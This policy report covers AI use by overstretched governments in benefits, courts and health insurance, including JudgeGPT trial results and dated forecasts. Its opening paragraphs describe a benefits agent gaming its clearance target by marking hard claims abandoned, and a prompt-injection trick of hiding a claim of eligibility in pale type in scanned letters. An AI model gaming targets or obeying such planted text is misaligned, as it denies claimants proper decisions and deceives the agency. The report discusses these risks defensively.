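Agents can also cheat by appearing to complete a task without doing what the user wanted. A benefits agent with a target for cleared claims might mark difficult ones as abandoned. If it did this to only 1 percent of a million claims, 10,000 people would not get a proper decision. An agency that judged the software by the size of the backlog would have no reason to look for these cases.

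Claimants, or the brokers they pay, could try to manipulate the model. Older software ignored the contents of a scanned letter, but a language model might treat a sentence in it as an instruction. For example, someone could add "the applicant has met all requirements" in tiny pale type. If the trick worked once, a broker could sell it to thousands of people. The agency could let the model extract only names and dates and leave the decision to separate code. That would block many hidden instructions but not detect a well-forged letter.

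Few poor countries can build their own leading models. The World Bank warns that AI companies are selling below cost to gain customers, and that free pilots, exclusive contracts and bundled features make it expensive to switch providers later. It recommends systems that work with several providers. A government that had let its experienced claims staff go would have little bargaining power if its provider raised the price. Open models, which a government can run on its own computers, offer some protection, but their share of notable new releases has fallen steadily since 2020. Singapore's AI agency set out to train its own model for South-East Asian languages, then switched to adapting open models as they improved.

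### Government use in 2025 and 2026

Governments under pressure have so far used AI mostly for support work. The table separates working systems from trials and plans.

| Stage | Country | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Working | India | Translating court decisions into regional languages |
| Working | Morocco and Tanzania | Transcribing and translating in courtrooms |
| Working | Brazil | Checking whether an appeal to the supreme court raises issues of general importance |
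| Working | Kenya | Suggesting mediators for court cases |
| Working | Philippines | Detecting fraud in health insurance claims |
| Trial | Pakistan | Helping trial judges with research and writing |
| Trial in development | Sri Lanka | Finding research for economic policymakers |
| Announced | Brazil | A laboratory for AI in social security |
| Recommended | Philippines | Checking the poverty register with AI |

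None of these systems uses a language model to grant or refuse a benefit, and some don't need a language model. Kenya's court software, for instance, assigns more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, based on each mediator's accreditation, availability and past results. Finding a mediator used to take up to ten days and now usually takes one. Court officers still make the final choice.

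The Indian, Moroccan and Tanzanian tools described in the Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* mostly help people understand what others have said or written. Brazil's supreme court tool goes further, doing a check in five seconds that took a civil servant 40 minutes, according to the World Bank. SCC Online reports that India's Chief Justice has promised AI will not take part in judicial decisions, but according to the same article, overworked judges will probably be tempted to let it. India has also written AI fraud detection into its new job guarantee law.

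Brazil's plans for using AI in benefits are at an early stage. Correio da Manhã's *INSS* (2026) reports that the social security minister created a laboratory in January 2026 to run proofs of concept, prototypes and controlled pilots. In *Fila do INSS ultrapassa 3 milhões de pedidos* (Imenes, 2026), the lawyer João Badari suggests using AI to sort claims by difficulty, while leaving final decisions in sensitive cases to people.

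In the World Bank's analysis of procurement records from many countries, only 7.6 percent of government AI systems were generative, while 78.5 percent used older methods for prediction and optimisation. In a survey in early 2026, none of the 12 low-income governments had enterprise licences for generative AI, compared with four of the 12 lower-middle-income governments. The clearest example of an agent that acts for the public is in Singapore, a rich country, where a tax chatbot can change payment plans and take payments.

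Procurement records don't show when officials use free chatbots on their own. In a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, cited by the World Bank, 44 percent had used AI tools for work but only 9 percent had received guidance. Officials could already be pasting people's files into public chatbots in a country with no government AI programme, and an auditor would find no record of it.

### Trials with judges and officials

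The largest experiment took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with eight in Brazil. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building JudgeGPT with the country's judicial academy, using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asked a question, the system searched 129,235 judgments and laws, passed the ten most relevant excerpts to the model, and cited them in its answer.

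The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, to three groups. The targeted training was six evening classes on how to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and how to check its answers.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general technology course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
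| General technology course only | 182 | comparison group | comparison group |

Judges who got the tool without training mostly did not use it. Training also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers are harder to verify.

Court output was harder to measure because the records covered whole districts. Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where many judges had received JudgeGPT and training in March 2024 with districts where few had. In a district where a fifth of the judges had received both, the courts resolved about 1,848 more cases that year, an increase of 6.3 percent. The appeal rate did not rise.

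This estimate held up when the researchers left out each region in turn, but it is weaker evidence than the usage figures. Judges volunteered for the study, so a district's share of trained judges depended partly on local enthusiasm. The court records also end in December 2024, before the two general-course groups started, so they cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. The effect is also surprisingly large. If the trained fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each resolved about 32 percent more cases while sending JudgeGPT only around five prompts a week. David Autor, an MIT economist, still considers the 6.3 percent gain credible, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

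It is too early to know whether the extra decisions were correct, because reversals by higher courts can take years. To get a measure sooner, the researchers used a GPT model to compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the courses. The model picked the later opinion in 59 percent of comparisons for trained judges and 42 percent for the comparison group. Two Pakistani lawyers given the same task matched the model's choices about 71 percent of the time.

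The chat logs give some reason for caution, because about a fifth of the prompts asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judge's job, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing an order with little input. The judges were still formally responsible, just as Telangana officials are when they approve the software's matches.

Smaller studies also suggest that the benefits depend on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) found that public-sector staff using generative AI did 17 percent better on a document task and finished it 34 percent faster, but produced 12 percent lower-quality work on a data task. A pension claim involves both kinds of work, because someone has to read the letter and add up the qualifying years.

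Evidence from clinics raises doubts about human review. In Nigeria, health workers found a language model's feedback helpful but could not reliably tell good advice from bad. In a Kenyan trial, alerts from a language model improved record keeping and adherence to guidelines but did not significantly improve patients' health. The World Bank, which describes both studies, calls the evidence mixed. A benefits office that measured only whether its files were complete could similarly improve its paperwork without paying more of the people who are eligible.

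Checking AI drafts can also take up the time saved by not writing them by hand. According to DW, India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, has said that AI is adding work for court staff. A 2018 government paper estimated that India's courts would need 324 years to clear their backlog at the then-current rate, so even a slight speedup or slowdown would affect many people.

### The dispute over the pace of adoption

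Some supporters of AI think poorer governments could move faster than rich ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* argues that poorer governments have fewer old computer systems to replace and that their people are comfortable with digital services. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) suggests that developing countries could achieve a century's progress in a decade if they improve their electricity supply, internet access, skills and institutions.

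This case is stronger where existing services are poor. Suppose an office receives 100 letters, answers 40 and gets four of those answers wrong. A model that answers all 100 and gets 15 wrong would raise the number of correct answers from 36 to 85, but also the number of wrong ones from four to 15. That may be worthwhile if people are asking when an office opens, but not if each wrong answer stops a pension.

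The claim about old systems is less convincing. INSS only finished moving off software from the 1990s in 2026. The World Bank reports that two thirds of the experts in a survey of Latin America and the Caribbean said government information systems were still only partly digital. Paper files are also an old system, and someone has to scan them, correct them and decide which version counts.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. A pension claim is very different from a research paper, but it can involve both kinds of task.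 It is easy to check whether the contributions add up to fifteen years, but much harder to verify whether a couple lived together.

Brazil's social security institute, INSS, said that at the end of 2025 it could act directly on only 1.05 million of its 3.04 million pending requests. It said the other 1.98 million were waiting for medical examiners, biometric checks or changes by the state computing company. Imenes sees this account partly as an attempt by INSS to spread the blame. If the figures are right, a model that instantly decided every claim within INSS's control would still have left about two thirds of the queue.

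Pilots often fail for similar reasons. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, recommends that governments improve their data and start with low-risk internal uses before automating important decisions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily let a bureaucracy run without people. The Pakistani trial also provides little evidence that governments can skip the slow work of training staff and correcting records.

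Organisational problems will probably slow some uses much more than others. Poor training limits the use of an assistant like JudgeGPT because officials must choose to open it, whereas a system that decides claims automatically does not depend on that choice. In a single year, INSS more than doubled the share of decisions made by software, and Kenya began charging premiums days after consultants warned that its formula was unfair. Overstretched governments can therefore adopt advanced AI quickly even if Kapoor and colleagues are right, but the training, correct records and working appeals that would protect claimants may take much longer.

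## Forecasts for governments under capacity pressure

A reference class forecast starts from the results of similar projects, whereas forecasters usually study a project's own plan, budget and managers' promises. *From Nobel Prize to project management* calls this use of similar projects the "outside view" and traces it to research by psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised choosing more than one class and thinking harder if their statistics conflict.

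### The reference class

The class used here consists of systems where the agency had more work than its staff and records could handle, the software settled decisions about real people, and public evidence shows what the government did once problems emerged. Fourteen systems from India, Kenya, Brazil, the Philippines and South Africa qualify, and their governments have not permanently withdrawn any of them.

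Zero withdrawals in 14 cases does not make the chance of withdrawal zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each outcome:

estimated chance = (withdrawals + 1) ÷ (systems + 2)

The table applies the rule to three ways of counting. The upper limit is the highest true withdrawal rate at which so few withdrawals would still occur one time in 20.

| Way of counting | Withdrawn | Estimated chance | Upper limit |
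|---|---|---|---|
| Each system separately | 0 of 14 | 6% | 19% |
| One case per country | 0 of 5 | 14% | 45% |
| With Australia and the Netherlands added | 2 of 16 | 17% | 34% |

Seven of the 14 systems are Indian, and several of those share the same identity database, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Counting by country rather than by system discards information, but it may reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

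Heeks roughly estimated that 35 percent of older e-government projects were never used or were abandoned immediately, a very different result from that for the 14 systems. But Heeks included projects that never started working, while all 14 systems had lasted long enough to decide real cases. Governments seem to abandon many systems before or just after launch and very few later. An AI pilot that a ministry has only announced may well be abandoned, but one that already decides claims will probably last.

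Selection bias adds more uncertainty. The class leaves out systems that were quietly dropped, so the true withdrawal rate could be higher. It also leaves out systems whose errors nobody has found, so typical detection delays are probably longer.

### What the three views predict

| | Automation replaces missing capacity | Automation excludes people to save money | Automation depends on existing capacity |
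|---|---|---|---|
| First uses of AI | Backlogs of ordinary claims | Fraud checks and reviews of current recipients | Support work, and decisions where records are good |
| Biggest gains | The most overstretched agencies | Agencies with savings targets | Agencies that already work fairly well |
| Wrongful refusals | Fall almost everywhere | Fall little, even as wrongful payments fall | Fall mainly where registers are accurate |
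| Officials' power to overrule | Grows, as software frees time for hard cases | Shrinks, because overruling costs money | Exists on paper, but busy officials rarely use it |
| Response to a known failure | A quick repair | A quick repair only if the agency was losing money | A promised repair that staff cannot finish |

Comparisons within a single agency are more useful than single examples of good or bad systems, because each view allows for exceptions. Brazil's audit court, TCU, found large differences between municipalities in how often the social security institute, INSS, grants benefits automatically. According to Grupo JML, one cause is inconsistencies in the contributions register.

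Suppose INSS starts using a model that reads documents, and wrongful refusals fall from 10 percent to 5 percent in towns with good records. In towns with bad records, the rate might fall from 20 percent to 8 percent if the model can replace missing capacity, because there are more errors to fix, but only to 18 percent if the model depends on capacity. A wish to save money would not easily explain the difference between towns, because the same agency runs the system in both.

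Researchers need to measure both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments to tell whether an agency is trying to save money or simply lacks capacity. An agency that lacks capacity would probably make both errors and be slow to correct either. One that mainly wants to save money would probably correct wrongful payments much faster than wrongful refusals.

### Nine dated forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's judgement as of 5 December 2026. "The five countries" are India, Kenya, Brazil, the Philippines and South Africa. Both national and state agencies count. Each answer needs support from an official document, audit, court record or detailed news investigation.

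| Forecast | Chance | Rule for deciding it |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, more of the five countries use language models to look for fraud in benefits or health insurance than to help refused claimants appeal | 80% | Count the countries with at least one working government system of each kind. A tie counts as no. |
| By the end of 2028, an agency in the five countries refuses benefit claims because of a language model's reading of the evidence, before any official has opened the file | 60% | The source must describe actual refusals, not a plan or pilot without real claimants. |
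| At the end of 2029, front-line officials can pay someone refused by the largest language-model system for benefit claims in the five countries, without a superior's approval | 30% | The written procedures decide. Void if no such system exists. |
| The first language model to settle benefit refusals in the five countries runs for over two years before an outsider publishes its error rate | 65% | Count from launch and decide by the end of 2030. Void if none launches by the end of 2028. |
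| In 2027 or 2028, a court in the five countries suspends an automated system for benefits, student funding, insurance premiums or fines, or rules it unlawful | 85% | The ruling must cover the whole system. It still counts if a higher court lifts it. |
| The first system that a court rules against in this way stays out of use for 12 months in a row | 20% | Decide by the end of 2029. Void if no court makes such a ruling. |
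| By the end of 2027, TCU reports that INSS has fully carried out its June 2026 order on undisputed pension amounts and notices | 30% | Partial compliance counts as no, and so does the absence of a report. |
| At the end of 2028, Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) still uses predicted income to set informal households' premiums | 80% | The regulations or SHA's own description of the method decide. |
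| By the end of 2028, at least one of Samagra Vedika, Family ID, SHA's premium score and INSS's automatic decisions uses a language model | 75% | The model must handle individual cases. A chatbot for general questions does not count. |

**First uses.** Fraud detection is already ahead of other uses. Otieno (2026) reports in *Duale* that an AI-driven system had rejected 12.7 billion shillings (about $98 million) in claims to Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) by late February 2026. The health minister, Aden Duale, called this "money saved, not lost". SHA had sent 1,188 files to criminal investigators, and prosecutors had charged 26 suspects. Some fraud is never worth prosecuting, and auditors and doctors support the system, according to Nairobi Leo. But counting every rejected claim as a saving ignores honest claims that the software may have rejected by mistake.

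Brazil similarly uses AI against fraud. A Gazeta do Acre's *INSS utiliza inteligência artificial para combater fraudes em atestados médicos* (2024) describes software that checks the doctor's name, signature and registration number on medical certificates. The Philippines uses AI against health insurance fraud, and India's new job guarantee law lists fighting fraud as a use for AI. Foreign donors are encouraging the same priorities. Healthy DEvelopments' *Unlocking the potential of AI for social health insurance* describes a course for African and Asian insurers in which claims processing and fraud prevention are among the main uses of AI. None of the known systems in the five countries helps refused claimants appeal. The probability is only 80 percent because many fraud systems use older methods, which would not count, and because an appeals chatbot would be cheap to build.

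**Refusals without review.** INSS's software refused 280,231 claims in six months without an official deciding them. Replacing some of the software's fixed rules with a language model would be a smaller change than letting it refuse claims without an official, which INSS has already done. However, the software still ignored the contents of attachments six years after its developer said it could extract text from them. The 60 percent estimate allows for a similar delay and for agencies keeping such refusals secret.

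**Power to overrule.** The one clear success among six earlier systems was in Andhra Pradesh, which let people collect their money when a fingerprint failed. Jharkhand's alternative required a working phone number, which few customers had, and Telangana's officials had to supply reasons and evidence. INSS and SHA left people to contest a decision afterwards. India's job guarantee has an exception process, but supervisors may not be able to use it in time. With one success in six, Laplace's rule gives 25 percent. A model that explains its refusals could help officials notice obvious mistakes, so 30 percent seems reasonable.

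A newer Indian system shows how little discretion a front-line worker may have. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, describes a health worker who spent ten minutes adjusting a woman's position, headscarf and lighting before a phone accepted her face and she could get her food ration. The Pulitzer Center, which supported the investigation, reports that failed checks have kept nearly half of eligible beneficiaries from getting rations. That is many times the share who reported in a 2019 survey that they had lost grain because of Aadhaar problems. The Pulitzer Center's figure may include women who had not enrolled or tried to collect, so it needs checking against a household survey.

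**Detection delay.** Outsiders took 16 months to measure errors in Jharkhand, 19 months in Kenya, and about six years in Telangana and Brazil. Two of the four delays were longer than two years, which suggests a 50 percent chance of a delay that long, before allowing for failures that remain hidden. Advanced AI could shorten the delay, because reporters could use it to generate thousands of invented applications and compare the results. But an agency could block such tests, and a supplier might update the model before anyone finished testing it. Hidden failures are a larger concern than this possible speedup, so the estimate rises to 65 percent.

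Between August 2022 and March 2026, courts ruled against Manila's traffic cameras, South Africa's income checks, and Kenya's health insurance law, student funding model and instant fines. That is slightly more than one ruling a year. If such rulings arrive at random at a rate of one a year, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − e⁻², or 86 percent. Capital News' *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division* (2026) reports that a judge moved a petition against Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) to the Milimani Division because similar petitions were already pending there.

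Of the five cases, only Manila's cameras then stayed off for a year, which gives a 29 percent chance under Laplace's rule. But an agency that relies on AI for all its claims could argue that switching it off would also stop payments, so 20 percent seems a better estimate. A government can also lose a case without having to stop. allAfrica reports that Kenya's High Court recently struck down a 2 percent fee that SHA paid for its information system because the public had not been properly consulted. The court then suspended the ruling for 120 days so that the government could fix the procedure.

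INSS has been slow to act on earlier audit criticism. In 2023, federal auditors criticised the maternity form's question about stopping work, but the question still led to refusals in 2025. INSS also began a 90-day trial of quality checks on automatic decisions in March 2025, and its auditors had seen no results when they finished testing. The 2026 order is fairly specific, which should make compliance easier, but INSS has to change its software and procedures, and TCU has to confirm the result by the end of 2027.

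**Reuse of failed systems.** The withdrawal counts suggest that the premium score used by Kenya's SHA has an 83 to 94 percent chance of surviving. The estimate falls to 80 percent because there is a presidential election in August 2027 and few informal workers pay. Political complaints have not ended the score so far. Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry* describes an earlier promise to review contributions and one MP's proposal to bring back the old insurer if the new scheme kept failing.

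SHA has also been adding data. According to The Star's *SHA to snoop on mobile money, KRA records* (2025), an SHA official said a new algorithm would raise the average informal premium from 560 shillings a month to 880. More data could improve the predictions, but a 57 percent average increase would also raise some bills that were already too high.

Governments may add AI to a troubled system, as India did when it introduced AI-based verification after five years of problems with fake attendance in its attendance app. A New India Samachar (2026) summary of the job scheme also lists biometric checks, satellite imagery and a monitoring dashboard. Brazil's social security ministry, which oversees INSS, has created an AI laboratory, and SHA already uses AI for hospital claims. The governments running at least two of the four systems named in the last forecast therefore have a clear interest in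 using AI in the same field.

Someone weighing the same cases could reasonably give most of these forecasts a probability 15 percentage points higher or lower. The outcomes are also linked, so a single event, such as INSS introducing a document-reading model, could settle several forecasts at once.

### More accurate software, the same number of errors

Better accuracy will not necessarily reduce the number of people harmed. Four quantities determine how many wrongful refusals remain:

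errors that stand = refusals × share wrong × (1 − share contested × share of contests that succeed)

If a hypothetical agency refuses 100,000 claims a month and 10 percent of the refusals are wrong, 10,000 eligible people are denied a benefit each month. If 20 percent of those people contest the decision and 80 percent of the challenges succeed, the agency corrects 1,600 errors and leaves 8,400 in place.

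The agency then installs a model that halves the error rate, but refusals double because applying is now easier or the agency reviews more existing recipients.

| Situation | Refusals | Wrong | Wrong and contested | Corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 8,400 |
| New model | 200,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 8,400 |
| New model, 60% of errors contested | 200,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 5,200 |
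| New model, 60% contested, same appeals staff | 200,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | about 840 | about 9,160 |

The agency could truthfully say that its refusals were twice as accurate, even though just as many eligible people would go without benefits. Helping more people appeal would get 3,200 of the wrongful refusals overturned, but only if the agency could hear the extra appeals.

The last row assumes that the office can't hear more appeals than before. Suppose 10 percent of people whom the old software rightly refused also appealed, so the office heard 11,000 appeals a month in total. If AI makes appealing easier and that share rises to 30 percent, the office receives 63,000 appeals a month but can still hear only 11,000. If it picks them at random, it hears about 1,050 of the 6,000 appeals from wrongly refused people and corrects about 840 errors. More errors then remain uncorrected than under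 the old software, and the queue grows by 52,000 appeals a month.

A large rise in refusals is realistic. INSS's monthly refusals grew by about two thirds between 2021 and early 2026, so its error rate would have had to fall by 40 percent to keep the number of wrongful refusals the same.

### Published forecasts

Gartner, a firm that sells technology advice to governments and companies, has published several numerical forecasts of government AI, which have become much bolder over time. Gartner (2024) predicted that fewer than 25 percent of government organisations would have public-facing services that used generative AI by 2027, because they feared failing in public. It expected internal uses to spread faster, and most government projects known so far are internal.

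Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80 percent of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. This could happen even if adoption is slow, because a government might count if one ministry used an agent to route letters while its pension office used none.

According to Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Next-Gen AI Trends Transforming Public Sector Innovation*, Gartner expects 60 percent of agencies worldwide to use AI agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens by 2029, up from less than 10 percent in 2025. INSS pushed automation unusually hard and still took about six years to automate 36 percent of its decisions. Language models can handle many more kinds of request than its software could, so agencies may now move faster. But none of the 12 low-income governments in the World Bank's early 2026 survey had even an enterprise licence for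 generative AI. Agencies in poorer countries therefore seem unlikely to meet Gartner's target.

Gartner also predicts that by 2029, 70 percent of agencies will require explanations and human involvement for all automated decisions affecting services. Gartner (2025) predicts that at least 80 percent of governments will have their use of AI independently audited by 2028. Formal rules could spread that quickly, but Telangana already required an official to approve each decision, and an audit can cover security and spending without measuring wrongful refusals. The forecasts in the table above are about whether an official can actually pay the claimant and whether an outsider has published an error rate, which are harder conditions to meet.

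Vota (2026), in *Please Build Social Services for AI Agents That Finish the Job*, expects most people to deal with their government through an AI agent within a few years. That could happen even where agencies adopt no new tools, because people can ask their own AI assistants to fill in forms and write appeals. An overstretched office might then receive far more paperwork before it has new tools to read it.

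### Early signs

Contracts will give some of the earliest evidence, often before a system has made any decisions. A supplier that earns a share of the savings, or a fee for each person it flags, profits from wrongful refusals as well as correct ones. Such terms would support the view that governments automate to exclude people. A contract that also pays for correcting records and training staff would suggest that the agency believes software needs administrative capacity to work. It also matters whether the contract lets auditors test the model and see its instructions, since Telangana refused to release its system's code by citing the supplier's rights.

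The rate at which officials override a model's decisions is informative only alongside an independent check of the same decisions. If 10 percent of the model's refusals are wrong and officials overrule 1 percent of refusals, they are missing at least nine in ten of the errors. A low override rate would be a good sign if the model were nearly always right. If the rate fell sharply after managers set a savings target, and the model had not become more accurate, that would suggest pressure on officials. If officials missed many errors because each had hundreds of files to approve, lack of capacity would be a better explanation than pressure.

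Published error audits need to report wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately. INSS's only performance indicator for automation counted completed decisions without distinguishing grants from refusals. Its auditors recommended tracking repeated claims and how often the institute reversed its decisions. INSS told Agência Pública that its quality programme found 84 percent of decisions in 2025 compliant. The programme's earlier figure of 91.8 percent counted cases whose outcome stayed the same, so the two may not be comparable. In *Automating Exclusion*, Kishwar and Goyal (2026) want India to publish refusal rates and the results of disputes, and to provide offline alternatives before it fully enforces face checks.

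The size of the backlog is a poor substitute for these figures because administrative changes can shrink it without AI. In January 2026, for example, INSS merged its regional queues into a national one, and Correio da Manhã reports that 2,375 staff began work on more than 105,000 claims within two weeks.

Appeal volumes are easier to obtain, but a rise could mean either that the software is making more mistakes or that people find it easier to object. The agency should therefore also publish how many appeals succeed and how long they take. It should count new claims as well, since one person in the INSS auditors' sample applied ten times in six months. The most useful comparison would be between strong and weak offices that adopt the same model. If wrongful refusals fall fastest in the weak offices, the software is replacing missing capacity. If they fall mainly in the strong ones, the software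 depends on existing capacity. If both kinds of office quickly stop overpaying people while wrongful refusals stay high, the agency is probably using the model to save money.
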